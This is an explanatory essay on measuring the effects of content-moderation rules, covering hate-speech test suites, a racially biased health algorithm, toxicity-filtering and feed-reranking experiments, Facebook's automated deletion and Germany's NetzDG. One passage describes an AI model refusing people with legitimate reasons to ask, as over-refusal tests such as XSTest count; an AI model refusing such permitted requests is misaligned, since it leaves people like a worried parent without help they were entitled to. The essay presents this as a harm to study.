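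*HateCheck* keeps only texts on which at least four of five annotators agreed with the expected label. It also leaves out humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends on contested values. The remaining answers are reliable partly because the hard cases were removed, but a new policy is often meant to settle those cases. Answers can also vary by place. For *SEAHateCheck*, local experts used national laws to help choose the protected groups. People living with HIV are on the lists for the Philippines and Vietnam but not on those for the other four countries.

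### Untested features and rare cases

Pairs can't reveal a problem with a feature that nobody thought to vary. Every text in *HateCheck* stands alone, so its tests could not have covered the question of forty senders. Röttger and colleagues accept that passing one of their tests shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, and recommend testing on real posts as well.

Real posts have the opposite limitation, because many rules seldom come up. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that two models applied Bluesky's 177 moderation rules and cited the ones they relied on. Each model left about half uncited. Those rules may concern rare content, or the models may have overlooked them. Writing a pair of cases for each uncited rule would help distinguish between these explanations.

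Pairs also don't show how common each kind of case is. Suppose a reader is wrong on 5 of 100 plain insults in a test set and on 60 of 100 comments that quote an insult to object to it. If the platform receives 50,000 plain insults and 1,000 such quotations a day, the reader makes about 2,500 daily mistakes on the insults and 600 on the quotations, even though its error rate is much higher on the quotations. To estimate how often each kind occurs, the platform needs a representative sample of posts, like the ones on which *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) evaluates hate speech detectors, including GPT-5.1. Error counts still wouldn't show how much harm is done when the 600 mistakes silence people who were objecting to abuse.

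## Can a rule be judged by the harm it prevents?

A system can reproduce its labels well and still fail the people it is supposed to serve. The best-known case comes from American health care, where some programmes give extra help to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so health systems use software to rank patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied one widely used product, which ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the product predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so comparing its predictions with its labels would have found nothing wrong.

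Yet at any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spent less on Black patients, which lowered their scores. In terms of the agreement formula, the software shared its errors about medical need with its labels. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

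As a remedy, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the spending label with a more direct measure of medical need, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that this improved both accuracy and equity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the finding comes from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. Records of illness also have gaps, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. The 46.5% is a calculation about who would receive help, so it doesn't show whether anyone's health would improve.

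Finding that out means following people over time. A platform could do the same with its harassment policy by enforcing different rules, or no rule, on comparable groups of users and comparing the results. It might count how many people stop posting after they receive abuse, or ask users how they feel. The platform can measure these downstream outcomes without anyone deciding whether "Go home, you clown" is harassment.

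### Hiding and reranking posts

Researchers can run experiments like this without a platform's help if volunteers install a browser extension that changes what they see. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used one to hide toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The experiment had 742 participants and took place in the summer of 2022, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Users with the filter spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic.

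In a later experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) measured the mental health of 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, some during the 2024 US election campaign and some outside it. The extension hid posts that scored above 0.33 on Perspective, the toxicity classifier. The score predicts what fraction of annotators would call a text toxic, so the filter in effect enforced the rule "hide anything that more than a third of annotators would call toxic". In the control groups, the extension either hid nothing or hid a similar share of posts at random.

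After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression had risen by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered group relative to the controls, with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.25. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding posts at random had no effect, so disruption of the feed can't explain the result. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts. The researchers suggest that users often learn from toxic posts what people close to them are arguing about.

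A rule based on annotators' judgments therefore seems to have made the people it shielded slightly worse off. But the experiment measured only the effect on readers. An extension on one person's computer leaves the posts visible to everyone else, so the experiment can't show what removing them would do for the people they attack. The researchers say their findings don't make moderation futile, and suggest platforms could label toxic posts and let users choose whether to open them.

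Moving posts down a feed is a milder intervention. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested it on X in the summer of 2024. They used a language model to check political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. For a week, one experiment moved hostile posts down users' feeds and a parallel one added more of them. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the opposing party, from 0 to 100.

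| Experiment | Participants, including controls | Change in warmth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but two independent results in opposite directions are harder to attribute to chance. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. They sent the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted. Users who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger when asked while scrolling, but the final survey showed no significant difference in emotions. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship had made them careful not to remove anything.

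Some ranking rules may reduce toxicity with little downside for users. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared three such rules over two months, using roughly 20 million posts and weekly surveys. One feed favoured posts likely to get reactions, one showed the newest posts first, and one ranked extremely prolific users and posts likely to be toxic lower. The third reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Users reported their own enjoyment, but measuring exposure to toxic content still depends on someone's judgment of what is toxic.

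### Comparing comments on either side of a threshold

Researchers can estimate the effects of Facebook's automated moderation without a randomised experiment. A classifier scores each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the policy on violence and incitement. If the score is above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from the default view. If it is above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns the author. Comments just above and just below the higher threshold are nearly alike, so the deletion probably explains any sudden difference in what happens afterwards. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

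Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied it to 412 million comments by adults in the US. The threshold didn't fully determine what happened to a comment, because a user's report could lead to deletion below it and other systems could prevent deletion above it. They therefore calculated

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome / jump in the probability of deletion

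with both jumps measured at the threshold. Suppose crossing it raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%, and authors commit 0.06 fewer violations in the following week. The effect of a deletion is then 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later violations in a thread of up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
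| Later comments in the same thread | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| Violations by a first-time offender in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Comments and posts by a first-time offender in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |

First-time offenders gradually went back to posting as much as before, but they still committed fewer violations after four weeks. In short threads, other people also committed fewer violations, perhaps because they never saw the deleted comment and so didn't reply with violations of their own. Deletion had no clear effect in longer threads, and hiding comments had no clear effect anywhere.

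These results depend on the old labels more than they appear to. A "violation" here is a comment that Facebook's moderation later hid or deleted, so users who learned to phrase threats in ways the system missed would appear to have reformed. The estimates also apply only to comments near the thresholds. They could help Facebook decide whether to delete slightly more or fewer comments, but they are of little use for judging the effect of deleting blatant death threats. Because Facebook already hides comments just below the deletion threshold, the estimates for deletion compare it with hiding, and may understate its effect compared with doing nothing.

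### A German law and attacks on refugees

Outcomes off the platform matter more, and the most ambitious attempt to measure them concerns Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). Eurozine's *No freedom to hate* explains that from October 2017 the act required large social networks to delete "obviously illegal" posts within 24 hours of a report or face fines of up to €50 million. According to HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024), the act was to be replaced by the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all online platforms since February 2024.

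Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, asked whether the law reduced attacks on refugees. They reasoned that any reduction should be largest in places where more people had been seeing anti-refugee posts. As a measure of exposure, they used the number of Facebook followers per person of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) in each municipality. Their model was

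incidents = θ × (AfD followers per person × after the law) + municipality effect + quarter effect + controls

where θ shows how much more incidents changed in exposed places than elsewhere. Their preferred estimate was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.002. They interpret this as 1% fewer incidents for each additional standard deviation of exposure. That percentage is rough, because the model uses a transformation of the counts that behaves like a percentage only when counts are fairly large, and most municipalities had no incidents in a typical quarter. The reduction also appeared when they used plain counts.

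Since nobody randomised the law, something else might have changed in the same places at the same time. The arrival of refugees slowed sharply in March 2016, but that was well before the law. Before it took effect, incidents had followed similar trends in more and less exposed municipalities. Afterwards, incidents rose in places with many AfD voters relative to other places, but fell in places with many AfD Facebook followers. A general calming of right-wing areas would have affected both in the same way. In a separate analysis, the researchers compared Germany with a weighted combination of other countries and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year.

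The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and attitudes toward refugees didn't improve. Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law worked partly by making attacks harder to organise. An earlier paper, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2017), used outages of Facebook and the internet to test whether social media contributes to such crimes.

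The law also affected what people posted. The toxicity of refugee-related tweets fell by 19% among users who had been the most toxic and by about 5% among AfD followers. Some of that drop came from the removal of toxic tweets, since the data contained only tweets that Twitter had left up. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, found a decrease in hateful tweets on migration but no change on other topics, whereas Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the most toxic users' tweets became less toxic in general. ZEW's *Legislation Effective Against Hate Speech on the Internet* reports an average reduction of 10% in hateful tweets.

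### Lawful posts and legitimate requests

A study that counts only attacks and toxic posts leaves out the harm a rule can cause by removing lawful speech. NetzDG fined platforms for leaving illegal posts up, which gave them a reason to delete anything doubtful. The amount of lawful speech they removed is unknown. The University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter* notes that the German government's 2020 evaluation lacked the data to judge the quality of removal decisions.

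Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the number of people using the affected platforms rose by about 8% compared with other platforms and countries, and they saw no strong rise in discussion of censorship. These findings are mildly reassuring, but people whose lawful posts are removed may keep using Facebook and say less. The researchers accept that a full assessment must include effects on free speech, which are harder to measure. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, argues that both NetzDG and the Digital Services Act endanger free expression by leaving decisions about speech to private companies. Even Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, accept that removing posts may distort debate and want moderation rules to be clear and narrow.

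An AI model does the equivalent harm when it refuses people with good reasons to ask. Over-refusal tests such as *XSTest* count these refusals but don't measure the harm they do. A nurse who is refused an answer about a dangerous dose can probably look it up in a minute, while a worried parent at night may have nobody else to ask. The test would count both refusals the same, and only a follow-up would reveal the difference.

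### Novices in a laboratory

Rules on dangerous biology have especially high stakes because they may prevent a catastrophe but may also obstruct students and medical researchers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial that helps show how much harm such a rule could prevent. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five biology tasks. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading AI models without the safety classifiers that can block risky requests. The trial therefore roughly compares a rule that blocks all AI help with a much more permissive one.

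Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed it, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished that the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through each task.

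The trial gives rule writers a reason not to infer harm from the quality of an answer. Models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they gave these novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory. An expert who labels an answer "dangerous" because it is accurate may be overestimating what a beginner could do with it.

The trial is a poor argument for dropping such a rule, though. It didn't rule out a substantial benefit, and trained people might gain more from the same help. AI models have also become much more capable since mid-2025, so a company that relied on such evidence would have to repeat the trial as its models improved. And a rule against very severe harm may be worth having even if it rarely makes a difference.

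### Why a rule's effects are hard to isolate

Serious harm is rare, so it is hard to measure whether a rule prevents it. Suppose one user in 1,000 leaves the platform each month because of harassment, and a new policy would reduce this to 0.8 in 1,000. The platform would need about 350,000 users under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if it leaves up 1,000 borderline messages and none leads to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. Delayed harm is even harder to measure, because the platform may have rewritten the policy before the results come in.

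When a policy deletes a comment, no one can observe what harm the comment would have done. Similarly, courts can observe whether a defendant released before trial commits another crime, but not whether a detained defendant would have. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this the selective labels problem. Suppose the new policy deletes every message in a pile-on, and over the next year no teenager leaves because of one. The year's records would be the same whether the policy prevented departures or pile-ons had never driven many teenagers away.

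Statisticians often handle missing cases by giving extra weight to similar cases they can observe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this often fails here, even if the records include everything relevant to the decision. If moderators delete every message of a certain kind, for example, no similar messages remain to reweight. Because the old moderators leniently let the forty messages to the teenager stand, the platform can at least find out what happened to her.

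Another remedy is to leave up a random sample of what the policy prohibits. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues object that this exposes people to harmful content and that malicious users could exploit it. The objection is weaker for comments that one defensible draft prohibits and another allows. The platform has to either remove those comments or leave them up anyway, and it could choose at random until it knows which is better.

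**The way a platform enforces a rule can matter more than its wording.** NetzDG mainly added deadlines and fines to the enforcement of existing prohibitions, so any benefit came with little change in what counted as illegal. The law may have worked through deletions, fewer toxic replies to toxic posts, or fear of punishment, and Jiménez Durán and colleagues say they can't separate these with their data. On Facebook, hiding a comment and deleting it with a warning also had different results, although both enforced the same policy.

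To test the wording alone, the platform would have to give two groups different drafts and keep the reader, the penalties and the speed of enforcement the same. The effect is likely to be small because two drafts usually agree on most comments. About 400 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations most of the time. If the drafts differ on only a tenth of the comments that matter and the effect shrinks in proportion, to 0.02, the platform needs about 40,000 per group. It should also assign drafts to whole communities instead of individual users, so that the two groups don't affect each other when deleting one person's comment changes how others in the thread behave.

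**A measure can lose its meaning when people are rewarded for improving it.** This is Goodhart's law. A platform that promises fewer harassment reports can keep its promise by making the report button harder to find. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* shows how a single measure can mislead even when nobody cheats. TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess users' reports of illegal content and Facebook took 41 days, but nearly 80% of the content reported to TikTok stayed up. Ranking the two by speed would have favoured TikTok regardless of what it decided. Platforms also removed over 85% of illegal content when expert organisations reported it through special channels, so an inspector who used only those channels would have overestimated how well platforms respond to ordinary users.

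Time spent on a platform is also a poor measure of benefit, because some people may be reading out of curiosity or anger. In the 2022 experiment, people spent less time online when the extension hid toxic posts. A company that took time spent as a sign of satisfaction would conclude that its users wanted those posts back.

### Choosing which outcomes count

These obstacles are practical, and a large enough platform could overcome some of them. A deeper objection is that someone has to decide which outcomes count, which is as much a value judgment as deciding which comments are harassment. In the experiments on toxic and hostile posts, filtering or demoting the posts made users' own writing less toxic in one study, increased anxiety and depression in another and improved feelings towards political opponents in a third. The interventions differed, but even if one policy had all three effects,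 people could reasonably disagree about whether it was good.

Suppose the platform tests two drafts on similar groups of users. The strict draft prevents 30 people from leaving because of abuse and wrongly removes 100 lawful comments. The lenient one prevents 20 departures and wrongly removes 20 lawful comments. The strict draft therefore prevents ten more departures but wrongly removes 80 more comments. It is better only if preventing one departure matters more than keeping eight lawful comments. The experiment can measure the differences between the drafts, but it can't determine how many lawful comments a departure is worth.

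Outcome measures can also contain value judgments that are easy to miss. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues put the cost of filtering toxic posts at about $158 per person. They estimated the loss in quality of life and valued it at participants' reported income, so the same symptoms would cost more in a richer group of users. The figure also leaves out the people the posts attacked, who weren't part of the study.

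The platform can state these choices openly, and people can debate them without reference to any particular comment. It can publish its list of outcomes and their weights before the experiment starts, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. A critic who thinks a departure is worth only five lawful comments can then redo the calculation and see that the lenient draft wins. Critics can't rework an old label this way, because it comes without reasons. Obermeyer and colleagues could challenge the hospital software partly because its target, cost, was explicit.

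This reply works only for outcomes that somebody measures. If the platform counts the people who leave but not those who stay and censor themselves, self-censorship gets a weight of zero, whether or not anyone chose that weight. Asking the people affected which outcomes to include would reduce that risk, and that question is easier for them to answer than what the right verdict is on each of a thousand comments.

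Some rules aren't meant to be judged by their outcomes. A platform that prohibits publishing someone's medical records would be unlikely to drop the rule if an experiment found that the victims were no more anxious than other users. They have a right to privacy whether or not violating it makes them ill. Similarly, someone may think it wrong to remove lawful political speech even if nobody is measurably worse off.

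Measured outcomes can still help show whether a rule protects the right it is meant to protect. Heiko Maas, the German justice minister who introduced NetzDG, argued that online threats silence people and so deny them their own freedom of speech. Researchers could test part of that claim by checking whether people who had received threats posted more after platforms began removing such threats. If they didn't post more, the law's supporters would lose one argument for it, but they could still maintain that nobody should have to endure threats.
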